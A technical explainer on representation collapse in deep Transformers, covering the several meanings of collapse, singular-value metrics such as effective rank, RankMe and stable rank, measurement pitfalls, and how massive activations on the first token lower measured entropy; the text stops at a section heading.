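# Representation collapse in deep Transformers: causes, measurement and consequences for training

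## What collapse of representations means in a Transformer

Representation collapse is a loss of variety in the vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs. Vectors that should differ become nearly alike, or they all lie along only a few of the many available directions. Researchers have used "collapse" for at least four distinct observations in Transformers, the network design behind today's large language models. Some occur in networks that have stopped learning, but others occur in language models that work well, so the term alone gives little indication of whether a model is working properly.

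### The parts of a Transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length (the model's width, or dimension) stays the same from layer to layer. The Transformer BERT-Base uses 768 numbers per token. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or representation. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns each hidden state into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

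Each layer, or block, has two working parts. Attention moves information between tokens. From every hidden state it computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors that come from multiplying the hidden state by learned weights. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* together give a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores for token *i* into positive weights that sum to one. The output for token *i* is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

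$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention matrix, a square table with one row for each receiving token and one column for each token it draws on. In GPT-type models, a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights, and then combines their results back to full width. BERT-Base has twelve heads per layer. An average of several points lies among them, so attention by itself tends to bring token representations closer together.

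The layer's other main part, the feedforward block, processes each token separately. In BERT-Base, it expands each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and reduces the result back to 768.

A skip connection adds the input of each part to its output, so the hidden state is a running sum, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output to it. Most current models also place a normalisation layer before each part. The original kind, layer normalisation, is used in GPT-2 and BERT. It subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Most newer language models, such as Llama, use the simpler RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and applies a learned scale, without subtracting the mean or adding a shift. Both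 kinds even out differences in length between token vectors.

### Rank and singular values

The representation matrix of a text at a given layer contains the hidden states of its tokens, with one row per token and one column per dimension. For a 100-token text in BERT-Base, this matrix has 100 rows and 768 columns.

Each row is a point in space. In three dimensions, the matrix has rank three if the points spread in three independent directions, rank two if they all lie on a flat sheet through the origin, and rank one if they all lie on a line through the origin. Real points rarely fit a sheet or line exactly. If they lie on a slightly crumpled sheet, the rank is three, although nearly all of their extent is in two directions. There is one singular value for each independent direction, and it measures how far the points extend that way. The crumpled sheet therefore has two large singular values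 and one close to zero. Almost every practical measure of collapse counts the large singular values in some way.

Singular values measure how far the points extend from the origin, not from the centre of the cloud, so a tight ball of points far from the origin looks much like a line unless one first subtracts the average row. Normalisation also affects exact rank and singular values differently. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proved that under mild conditions layer normalisation preserves the number of independent directions in which tokens differ from one another, but it changes the singular values because it shortens long vectors and lengthens short ones.

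### Four things that share a name

| Term | What each row of the matrix holds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rank collapse | the hidden state of one token in a single text | the rows come to point in one direction as layers accumulate |
| Dimensional collapse | one vector for each of many inputs | the rows fill only a few of the available dimensions |
| Compression valley | the hidden state of one token in a single text | a few directions dominate in the middle layers, and the spread recovers later |
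| Attention collapse | the attention weights of one token in one head | the rows become nearly the same |

**Rank collapse.** Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that in a network of attention layers alone, without skip connections or feedforward blocks, the vectors for all tokens in a text converge to a single vector extremely fast as layers are added. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, produced the effect in trained models by scaling down the skip connections of small 12- and 24-block language models to 2% of their normal strength during training. The tokens collapsed onto nearly one direction, and the prediction error rose to 7.55–7.63 nats (units of natural logarithm). A model that uses only the frequency of each token scores 7.64, so the networks had lost almost everything they had learned about context.

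The tokens were still alike at the last block and stayed so through 4,000 further training steps, so this was not a compression valley. Rank collapse does not have to come with dimensional collapse. The theorem applies to one text at a time, and the vector its tokens converge to depends on the text, so a thousand texts could in principle end at a thousand well-separated points.

Ordinary trained models show a milder form of collapse, if any. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) compares pairs of tokens in GPT-2 Medium and reports a group of tokens whose cosine similarity to one another is 1, so their representations point in the same direction, while the remaining tokens stay distinct.

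The term **dimensional collapse** comes from work on images. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained a network with SimCLR, a method that rewards similar vectors for two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar vectors for different pictures. They collected the network's 128-number vectors for the ImageNet validation images and found that some of the singular values of the vectors' covariance matrix had dropped to zero. Each picture has a single vector in this setup, so rank collapse in the sense above, where the tokens of a sequence become alike, cannot arise.

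For language models, the equivalent table has one row per text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fills each row with the last token's vector at the last layer, while Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, average all the token vectors of a text. They call the spread of tokens within one text prompt entropy and the spread across texts dataset entropy.

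Skean and colleagues also described the **compression valley**. In models trained to predict the next token, matrix entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate, drops in the middle layers and later recovers. The change is milder in BERT, which learns by filling in masked words. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop to 0.02 bits in Llama-3-8B.

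Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute near-zero entropy to one token, usually the first, whose vector becomes so much longer than the rest that its direction dominates the spectrum. When they removed the first layer's feedforward output for that token alone, the entropy of Llama-3-8B stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits, which would be impossible if the other tokens were parallel. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) instead interprets near-zero entropy in its baseline model as a sign that the tokens have merged.

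Across texts, the middle layers of this same model look far from collapsed. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors for 20-token sequences in five language models, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally, even if the cloud curves. It peaked in the middle layers, and in four of the five models the rise began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. The peak disappeared when the text was shuffled. The estimates are small, on the order of ten against a width of 4,096, and intrinsic dimension is not a count of singular values. But it is a lower bound on the number of directions the cloud occupies, so a valley within each text is compatible with growing variety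 between texts.

**Attention collapse.** Here the matrix contains attention weights, not hidden states. In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 Small and counted how many singular directions account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values of an attention matrix. The average count was 8.40 in layers 1–4, 9.48 in layers 5–8 and 1.22 in layers 9–12.

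Two different patterns produce such a number. Each token may spread its attention evenly over the whole text, or each may put nearly all of it on the same token, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. Spreading attention evenly blurs what the head passes on. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, the head passes on almost nothing, and the skip connection carries each token's own vector past the head. The hidden states can remain distinct in both cases. GPT-2 predicts different next tokens at different positions, which would be impossible if its final hidden states were all identical. Sinks and compression valleys usually appear together, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that sinks persisted in some models after the compression was removed.

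Using the same terms for representations and attention matrices causes errors. *Integral Transformer* (2025), for example, defines rank collapse as a falling effective rank of layer representations but tests for it by measuring the rank of attention matrices. A higher attention-matrix rank does not show whether the representations have collapsed.

### Neural collapse, and why spread can be stored information

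A fifth term, neural collapse, describes how an image classifier represents classes late in training. The last-layer vectors of all images in a class gather at the class mean, while the means of different classes move apart into a regular arrangement. Model collapse is the decline of models trained on the output of other models, and mode collapse is a model's tendency to produce the same few outputs. These two are even less related to representation collapse because neither describes hidden states.

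In a language model, the natural class is the next token, so all positions where the next word is "river" form one class. Spread among the hidden states of a class need not mean that training is unfinished, as the analogy with image classifiers might suggest. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured this spread near the last layer of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Differences between contexts that share a next token made up 79–91% of all variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, where they made up 69%. Differences between broad categories of token made up only 4–12%, again except in GPT-2 XL. These shares changed little across a hundredfold range of model size.

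Some of this spread is compulsory. Take a category with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and suppose that the right choice between them depends on the context. The model settles the choice by a margin, the score of *a* minus the score of *b*, and the margin is a linear function of the hidden state. If all hidden states in the category were the same, the margin would be constant and the context could make no difference. Abrahao turned this into a lower bound:

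$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I$$

Here *D* is the variance of the hidden states within the category, $\bar q$ the average probability of *a*, *R* a limit on how strongly the unembedding weights separate the two tokens, and *I* the information the context carries about the choice. The proof first shows that if the context is informative, the probability of *a* must have at least a certain variance. The function that turns margins into probabilities has a slope of at most one quarter, so the variance of the margin must be at least sixteen times that of the probability. The margin, in turn, can vary only if the hidden states do.

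Suppose half of the contexts make *a* 90% likely and the other half make it 10% likely. The context then carries 0.37 nats of information about the choice, so the bound requires a margin variance of at least 1.47. The margin is either +2.2 or −2.2, so its actual variance is 4.83.

The inequality held for all 286 token pairs that Abrahao measured, though the median variance was 21 times the minimum it requires. The proof covers only categories of two tokens, and the general case remains a conjecture. The bound also does not account for the whole 79–91%. A category's total variance did not follow the information measure, but the spread between the average vectors of its different tokens did in all 16 combinations of model and grouping. Abrahao suggests that the rest of the variance stores context for other parts of the prediction, which is plausible but not established by the bound. The bound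 does imply that zero spread is not the ideal for a language model.

### Questions to put to a reading of collapse

Someone who finds a low rank or entropy in a model has five questions to answer in order, because a mistake in one makes the later answers unreliable.

1. What did the measurement cover? The matrix may hold tokens of one text, vectors from many texts or attention weights, and the statistic may or may not involve subtracting the average row first. Hofmann and Mäder subtract it; Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not.
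2. Is the reading real? One very long vector can produce a near-zero entropy by itself, and a matrix of 100 tokens cannot have a rank above 100 however wide the model is.
3. What caused it? Low rank has several sources. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) points out that networks for graph data reach it merely by averaging neighbours over and over, without any learned attention, and so adds a control to separate the two routes.
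4. Does it do harm? Only the loss or a task score can tell. When Hofmann and Mäder repaired the skip connections of collapsed networks, those that regained their rank still finished 0.21–0.56 nats behind healthy ones. In the models of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, on the other hand, simple classifiers worked best on hidden states from the compressed middle layers.
5. What would change it? The answer depends on the cause more than on the size of the reading. Hofmann and Mäder added loss terms that directly rewarded a higher rank, and not one collapsed network recovered. Restoring the skip connections to full strength, at the pace at which they had weakened them, brought the rank back in all 18.

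## How to measure collapse from singular values

A collapse score reduces a matrix with thousands of entries to one number. Measuring collapse this way involves six choices: which matrix to use, which rows to fill it with, whether to centre and rescale the rows, how to compute the singular values, how to summarise them, and which scores to compare. Different choices can lead two people to disagree about whether the same layer has collapsed.

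### Choosing the matrix

The representation matrix $X$ usually contains hidden states, with $n$ rows $x_i$ (tokens or texts) and $d$ columns (dimensions). The layer number alone does not determine $X$, because each block can be read at several points. Skean and colleagues measured matrix entropy after each part of a block. They found only mild compression in the attention and feedforward outputs before the skip connection added them to the residual stream, and a marked drop in entropy after the addition.

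The value vectors of a single attention head form a matrix, which in BERT-Base has 64 columns because twelve heads share the 768 dimensions. The singular values of this matrix show how varied the vectors are before the attention weights combine them. The head's output is the attention matrix times the value matrix, so the rank of the output cannot exceed the rank of either matrix.

An attention matrix describes how a head mixes tokens, but not the content it mixes. In GPT-type models, its exact rank is useless for measuring collapse. Tokens do not attend to later ones, so every entry above the diagonal is zero, and softmax makes every diagonal entry positive. A triangular matrix with a positive diagonal always has full rank, even if every token puts 99.9% of its attention on the first. Detecting this concentration requires a graded statistic, such as the count of directions that Sanyal and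 colleagues used.

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input. Each singular value is the factor by which a small change of the input along one direction grows or shrinks. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) measured Jacobians in untrained networks of feedforward blocks by running a random Gaussian input through the network, evaluating the derivatives at the resulting activations, and averaging over independent draws of weights and input. In a network with attention, the full Jacobian is much larger because it links every input token to every output token.

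Backpropagation sends gradients through this same Jacobian, so its singular values show whether the gradients stay varied. The singular values don't measure how far apart real inputs are. For example, a network that passes every vector on unchanged has a Jacobian whose singular values all equal 1, but if its inputs are collapsed, its outputs are equally collapsed.

The unembedding matrix has one row per vocabulary item, and its singular values can be computed without running any text through the model. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues measured the effective rank of this matrix in 108 small language models they trained for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026). This rank correlated little with the effective rank of the last token's final hidden states, so neither measurement can replace the other.

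### Choosing the rows

When the rows of the matrix are the vectors of all tokens in one prompt, its singular values show rank collapse and compression valleys. Researchers usually compute a score for each prompt and average the scores. The average cannot show whether a model gives different prompts nearly the same vectors.

If the matrix has one row per prompt, its singular values show dimensional collapse but not the merging of tokens within a text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* uses the last token because a GPT-type model computes that token's vector from the whole text and uses it to predict the next token. However, if every prompt ends in a full stop, the rows share whatever the model stores about full stops. Skean and colleagues average over the tokens, which avoids this, but if the first token's vector has a very large norm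 and is much the same in every text, the averages share a large common part.

Some researchers pool the tokens of many inputs in one matrix, which mixes the spread of tokens within each input with the spread between inputs. *The Inductive Bottleneck* (Awadhiya, 2025) reports that a small vision Transformer used about 95% of its 384 dimensions on satellite images. The model treats each 256-by-256 image as 256 patches, with one token per patch, so a single image could span at most about two thirds of the dimensions. The 95% must therefore come from several images together.

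The input text also affects the measurement. When Skean and colleagues replaced more and more tokens in a prompt with repeats, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. Random tokens raised entropy in the first few layers. Comparisons between models or checkpoints should therefore use the same prompts.

### Centring and scaling the rows

Centring means subtracting the average row $\bar x$ from every row. Suppose each of 100 token vectors in 768 dimensions is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a private vector of length 1, with the private vectors perpendicular to one another and to the shared vector. Before centring, the largest squared singular value is 10,001 and the other 99 are 1.

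Without centring, the stable rank is 1.01 and the layer looks collapsed. Centring removes the shared vector and leaves ninety-nine equal singular values, so the stable rank is 99. Both values are correct, because the tokens are nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, but the differences between them point in as many directions as possible.

The centred rank can miss collapse because it depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. If the private vectors were a thousand times shorter, it would still be 99. In a fully collapsed layer, centring leaves only rounding errors, whose spectrum can look like that of a healthy layer. A centred rank therefore needs a measure of absolute spread alongside it, such as the distance from the row mean defined below.

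Scaling each row to unit length prevents a single very long token from dominating the spectrum. It also comes close to what the next block receives, because RMSNorm does the same apart from a constant and a learned scale for each dimension. The raw rows describe the residual stream itself, where the same block output turns a short vector further than a long one. The order of centring and scaling matters, because centring first means that angles are measured from the mean row.

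Papers differ on whether "covariance" implies centred features. *α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues) and *Tracing the Representation Geometry* assume centred features, but Awadhiya uses the word for the plain product $X^\top X$, as do Skean and colleagues.

### Computing the spectrum

A singular value decomposition of $X$ gives the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ directly. One can also get their squares as eigenvalues of either $XX^\top$ or $X^\top X$. The first is the $n \times n$ Gram matrix, which holds the dot product of every pair of rows. The second is $d \times d$ and, if the rows are centred, equals the covariance matrix up to a constant factor.

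Both have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose $XX^\top u = \lambda u$ with $\lambda \neq 0$. Multiplying both sides by $X^\top$ gives

$$X^\top X\,(X^\top u) = \lambda\,(X^\top u)$$

so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $X^\top X$, with eigenvector $X^\top u$. That vector cannot be zero, because its squared length is $\lambda \lVert u \rVert^2$. The same argument works in the other direction. Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Seq-VCR*, point out that the covariance matrix is cheaper when there are more tokens than dimensions. For a 100-token text in BERT-Base the Gram matrix is the smaller one, at 100 by 100 against 768 by 768.

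Forming either product squares the singular values, which reduces precision. In single precision, which carries about seven digits, a singular value below roughly 1/3,000 of the largest is lost to rounding error. Statistics that give weight to small singular values therefore need the direct decomposition.

Exact rank is also a poor statistic because rounding leaves almost no computed singular value at exactly zero. The standard practice is to count only the values above a threshold. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) uses an entropy-based count to avoid choosing a threshold.

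### Summarising with means and angles

Two statistics need no singular values. The distance from the row mean, here as a fraction of the total squared length, is

$$D(X) = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar x \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

It is zero when all rows are identical. Average cosine similarity compares every pair of different rows:

$$C(X) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert\, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

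For rows of unit length, $D = \frac{n-1}{n}(1 - C)$, so each can be computed from the other. Both can miss a collapse to rank one. If 50 tokens sit at a unit vector $v$ and 50 at $-v$, the rank is one, but the average cosine similarity $C$ is −0.01 and the distance from the mean $D$ is at its maximum.

### Summarising the spectrum

The other statistics start from the share of each direction in the sum of squares:

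$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The shares add up to one, so they have an entropy like any probability distribution. The matrix entropy is

$$S_1 = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It is zero when one direction holds everything and reaches $\log k$ when $k$ directions have equal shares. The Rényi form adds an order $a$, a positive number that sets how strongly large shares count:

$$S_a = \frac{1}{1-a} \log \sum_i p_i^{\,a}$$

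As $a$ approaches 1, this becomes $S_1$. The exponential of $S_a$ converts the entropy into a number of directions, and three common statistics are cases of it:

- Order 1 gives the effective rank, $e^{S_1}$, here from squared singular values.
- Order 2 gives the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. Researchers call $S_2$ the collision entropy.
- As the order goes to infinity, the result is the stable rank, $1/p_1$, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one.

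For $k$ equal shares, the stable rank, the participation ratio and the effective rank from squares all equal $k$. Otherwise, measures of higher order give lower values, so the stable rank is the lowest of the three and the effective rank from squares is the highest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report the largest share, $p_1$, as anisotropy, so a value near one in their results means a stable rank near one. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) shows that for centred rows the stable rank also equals NE Sum, a statistic from image research.

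The participation ratio needs no eigenvalues, because $\sum_i p_i^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix divided by the square of its trace (the sum of its diagonal). For rows of unit length this becomes

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\overline{\cos^2}}$$

where $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the average squared cosine over all pairs of different rows. Squaring removes the blind spot of the plain average. For the tokens at $v$ and $-v$ every squared cosine is 1, and the participation ratio is 1, as it should be.

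RankMe, the statistic that Garrido and colleagues proposed, is also the exponential of an entropy. It starts, however, from the singular values without squaring them:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} + \epsilon$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite when a singular value is zero.

α-ReQ describes how fast the spectrum falls. Agrawal and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix in many image models roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. They plot the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its position and fit a straight line, whose slope is $-\alpha$. A large α means a steep fall and few directions in use, so the scale runs opposite to that of the ranks. The exponent from unsquared singular values would be half as large, since $\sigma_i$ is the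 square root of $\lambda_i$ up to a constant.

The fitted slope depends on which eigenvalues are included, because a spectrum that falls gently at first and steeply later has no single slope. Arputharaj and colleagues fitted the line from the tenth eigenvalue to the one at 90% of the width, a range they call heuristic. They also found that real spectra often stay nearly flat and then drop sharply, unlike a power law with positive α.

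Arputharaj and colleagues also compared how sensitive these scores are on artificial spectra. Near a flat spectrum, the stable rank changed sharply with the spectrum's shape, while RankMe changed little. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, carried almost no information there and was most sensitive for very steep spectra. A change in the spectrum can therefore show up in one score but not in another.

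### One matrix, two effective ranks

Suppose a matrix has four singular values whose squares, as shares of their sum, are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The largest share contributes $-0.97 \ln 0.97 = 0.030$ to the entropy, and each of the others contributes $-0.01 \ln 0.01 = 0.046$. The total is 0.168 nats, and $e^{0.168} = 1.18$.

The other convention starts with square roots, which puts the singular values in the proportion 0.985 to 0.1 to 0.1 to 0.1. Dividing by their sum of 1.285 gives one share of 0.767 and three of 0.078. The entropy of these shares is 0.800 nats, and $e^{0.800} = 2.23$.

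| Statistic | Computed from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | squared singular values | 1.03 |
| Participation ratio | squared singular values | 1.06 |
| Effective rank | squared singular values | 1.18 |
| Effective rank, as in RankMe | unsquared singular values | 2.23 |
| Exact rank | count of nonzero singular values | 4 |

The unsquared version is always at least as large as the squared one. Squaring turns a ratio of about 10 to 1 between two singular values into about 97 to 1, so the leading direction takes a larger share of the total and the entropy falls. Skean and colleagues state the opposite as a theorem, that the effective rank from unsquared values is at most $e^{S_1}$. Their proof assumes that the singular values and their squares both sum to one, which is possible only if exactly one singular value is nonzero. For any other matrix the inequality is reversed, as the example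 shows.

Papers use the same names for both conventions. Garrido and colleagues, Everett, and Kulkarni and colleagues leave the singular values unsquared. *Tracing the Representation Geometry* reports "RankMe" but normalises the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are squared singular values. The difference is easy to miss because that paper writes $\sigma_i$ for the eigenvalues, which makes its formula look just like the original. Awadhiya computes the same squared version and calls it Effective Encoding Dimension.

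RankMe can be computed from the singular values or from their squares, and both conventions are valid. Using the unsquared values gives weak directions more weight, which helps if those directions carry information and misleads if they are noise. Two papers may therefore report different scores for the same matrix, such as 2.23 from the unsquared values and 1.18 from the squared ones.

### Traps in comparing scores

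Short prompts read low, because the number of rows caps the rank. Even well below that cap, a small sample distorts the reading. Suppose that vectors of unit length spread evenly over all $d$ directions. The average squared cosine between two of them is $1/d$, and the formula above gives a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)/d}$$

For a width of 4,096, 100 rows give an estimate of 98, and 4,096 rows give 2,048, half the true value. Reaching 90% of the true value takes about 37,000 rows. Real spectra fall off, so fewer rows are enough. Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 rows gave a highly accurate estimate on their image models.

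When the matrix comes from a single prompt, adding rows requires a longer text. Skean and colleagues found that longer prompts raised the entropy of Pythia-410M's representations, though more slowly after they normalised for length. The simplest way to control for length is to cut all prompts to the same number of tokens.

Papers use different logarithm bases and divisors. The entropy of the worked example is 0.168 in nats and 0.242 in bits, and the effective rank is 1.18 only if the exponential uses the same base as the logarithm. *Variable-Width Transformers* divides the entropy by $\log r$, where $r$ is the rank of the matrix, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. Everett and Awadhiya divide the effective rank by the width, and Kulkarni and colleagues divide it by the smaller of the width and the vocabulary size.

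Readers can badly misjudge collapse from an entropy value without its unit. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues label one plot as normalised entropy but describe its values in bits. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to about 1.4 effective directions, while a normalised entropy of 0.5 for a matrix of rank 100 corresponds to 10.

Not normalizing the eigenvalues can reverse a trend. Skean and colleagues define matrix entropy using eigenvalues divided by their sum, but they omit this division in a proof about the spread across $N$ texts. They get an entropy of about $\log(D^2/N)$ for $D$ dimensions, which falls as $N$ grows. With the division, the same set-up gives about $\log N$ as long as $N$ is well below $D$, so the entropy rises with $N$.

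Scores from models of different width are not comparable, and dividing by the width does not repair this. Arputharaj and colleagues generated power-law spectra for widths from 100 to 5,000. For positive α, both RankMe and the stable rank still fell with width after the division. The case α = 1, where the eigenvalues are in the proportion 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, shows how large the effect can be:

| Statistic (squared singular values) | Width 768 | Width 4,096 |
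|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Stable rank divided by width | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Effective rank | 152 | 431 |
| Effective rank divided by width | 20% | 11% |
| Matrix entropy divided by log of width | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The two spectra have the same shape, yet by the measure in the second row the wider model looks four times as collapsed. Entropy divided by the logarithm of the width comes closest to giving both models the same value here. According to *Tracing the Representation Geometry*, α does not change with the model's width, unlike RankMe. That holds for a true power law, but for other spectra α can depend on width if the fitting range ends at 90% of the width, because the range then changes with the model.

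Comparing layers within one model avoids the width problem, since the hidden states all have the same number of dimensions, but high scores still need careful interpretation. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses matrix entropy to choose a layer for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. In Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy was high at the first layer, dropped sharply and peaked again around layer 27. Because of the high entropy at the first layer, the method selects only from layers past the middle of the network.

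If the prompts, rows and formula stay fixed across checkpoints of one training run, a change in the score reflects a change in the model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry* repeated its measurements with different numbers of prompts, prompt lengths and datasets, and the trends over training held. Using the same procedure is not enough to make scores comparable between separately trained models. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method, and Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing only models with matched training settings. In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, batch size and weight decay (a training rule that keeps weights small) alone strongly changed the effective rank.

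## How a single very large token lowers the measured rank

In the middle layers of many trained language models, the hidden state of one token, usually the first, is hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Most of that length comes from a few extreme entries, called massive activations. In a matrix with one hidden state per row, the squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared row lengths, so one very long row can make a single singular value account for almost all of the total. The effective rank can then fall to about one, even if the other tokens vary widely. In October 2025, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the compression valley to this effect and linked it to the attention sinks that appear in the same layers.

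### Three changes at the same depth

They ran 7,500 school maths problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters and recorded three quantities after every layer: the matrix entropy, the norm (length) of the first token's hidden state, and the sink rate. The sink rate is the share of heads in which the attention to the first token, averaged over all tokens, is at least 30%.

The first token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first six layers. At the same depth, the entropy fell and the sink rate rose to nearly 1. The curves were much the same for code, web text and harder maths problems, and for a single prompt in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. Each model has its own fixed layer for the jump, which in Pythia 410M is layer 5 for every prompt. In the Pythia training runs, all three changes appeared together at about step 1,000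 of 143,000.

The researchers standardised each curve and correlated the changes from one layer to the next. Changes in norm had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation 0.18 across models) and 0.58 with changes in the next layer's sink rate (standard deviation 0.25). Llama 3 8B is an extreme outlier because its first token has a very large norm in almost every layer. This leaves few changes to correlate, which weakens the average correlations and widens their spread.

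The effect depends only on how long the large token's vector is relative to the others. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is already long when it enters the network, and the early layers create the gap by shortening the other tokens' vectors.

### Where the long vector comes from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how extreme values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write them. In Qwen3 8B, this is the feedforward block of layer 7 out of 36. Feedforward blocks in these models multiply two linear functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For a few output dimensions, almost all of this growth depends on one input direction, which is nearly the same for each of them. A token that points in that direction therefore receives huge values in all of these dimensions.

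The first token nearly always points in that direction. It can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In seven models, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also point in that direction, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

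The skip connections then carry the long vector forward. In the affected dimensions, the middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the vector persists until one or more late blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign. This explains why the entropy drop that Skean and colleagues measured appears mainly in the residual stream, which contains the long vector. The 2026 paper *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also found that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards.

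The normalisation layer before each attention block shrinks the long vector to ordinary length, which leaves all but its few extreme entries close to zero. After this step, all such tokens have nearly identical vectors, with cosine similarities close to 1. Their keys are nearly constant from text to text, and a head can learn to attend to these tokens when the others have no useful information for it.

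### Why one long row forces the entropy down

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a long row must lower the entropy. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all other tokens, and $\theta_i$ the angle between token $i$ and the first token. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ over all unit vectors $v$, so any particular $v$ gives a lower bound. Choosing $v$ to point along $x_0$ gives

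$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \lVert Xv \rVert^2 = M + \sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i = M + \alpha R$$

Here $\alpha$ is an average of the squared cosines, weighted by squared length. It is 0 if every other token is perpendicular to the first and 1 if all are parallel to it. Since the squared singular values add up to $M + R$, the largest direction has a share of at least

$$p = \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

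For a given largest share, the entropy is highest when the remaining directions share the rest equally. With $r$ directions in all, this gives

$$S_1 \;\le\; -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

The bound holds whenever $p$ is at least $1/r$, as it is when one token dominates.

For a text of 512 tokens with $M/R = 100$ and $\alpha = 0$, we have $p = 100/101 = 0.990$, and the three terms of the bound are 0.010, 0.046 and 0.062. The entropy is at most 0.12 nats, compared with 6.24 for 512 equally strong directions. The bound holds even if the other 511 tokens are all perpendicular to one another.

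Because $M$ is a squared length, the first token needs to be only 226 times as long as each of the others, if they are equally long, for $M$ to be 100 times $R$. This is well below the factors of 1,000 or more in real models. The table gives results for other lengths when the 511 remaining tokens are perfectly distinct.

| Length of first token relative to each other token | Matrix entropy (nats) | Effective rank (squared singular values) |
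|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.24 | 512 |
| 10 | 5.66 | 288 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 226 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 1.01 |

In Pythia 410M, the bound is loose in the early layers and nearly exact in the middle ones. In the middle layers, the alignment term $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$, so the length of the first token almost entirely determines the entropy. The theorem therefore guarantees that the entropy is low, but it does not imply that the other tokens have become alike. The entropy would be close to zero whether the other 511 tokens were distinct or identical.

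Centring does not help, because in a 512-token matrix it removes only 1/512 of the long row's contribution to the total. Using unsquared singular values, as RankMe does, helps a great deal, raising the effective rank from 1.1 to 140 in the example where the long row has length 226.

### Removing the long vector

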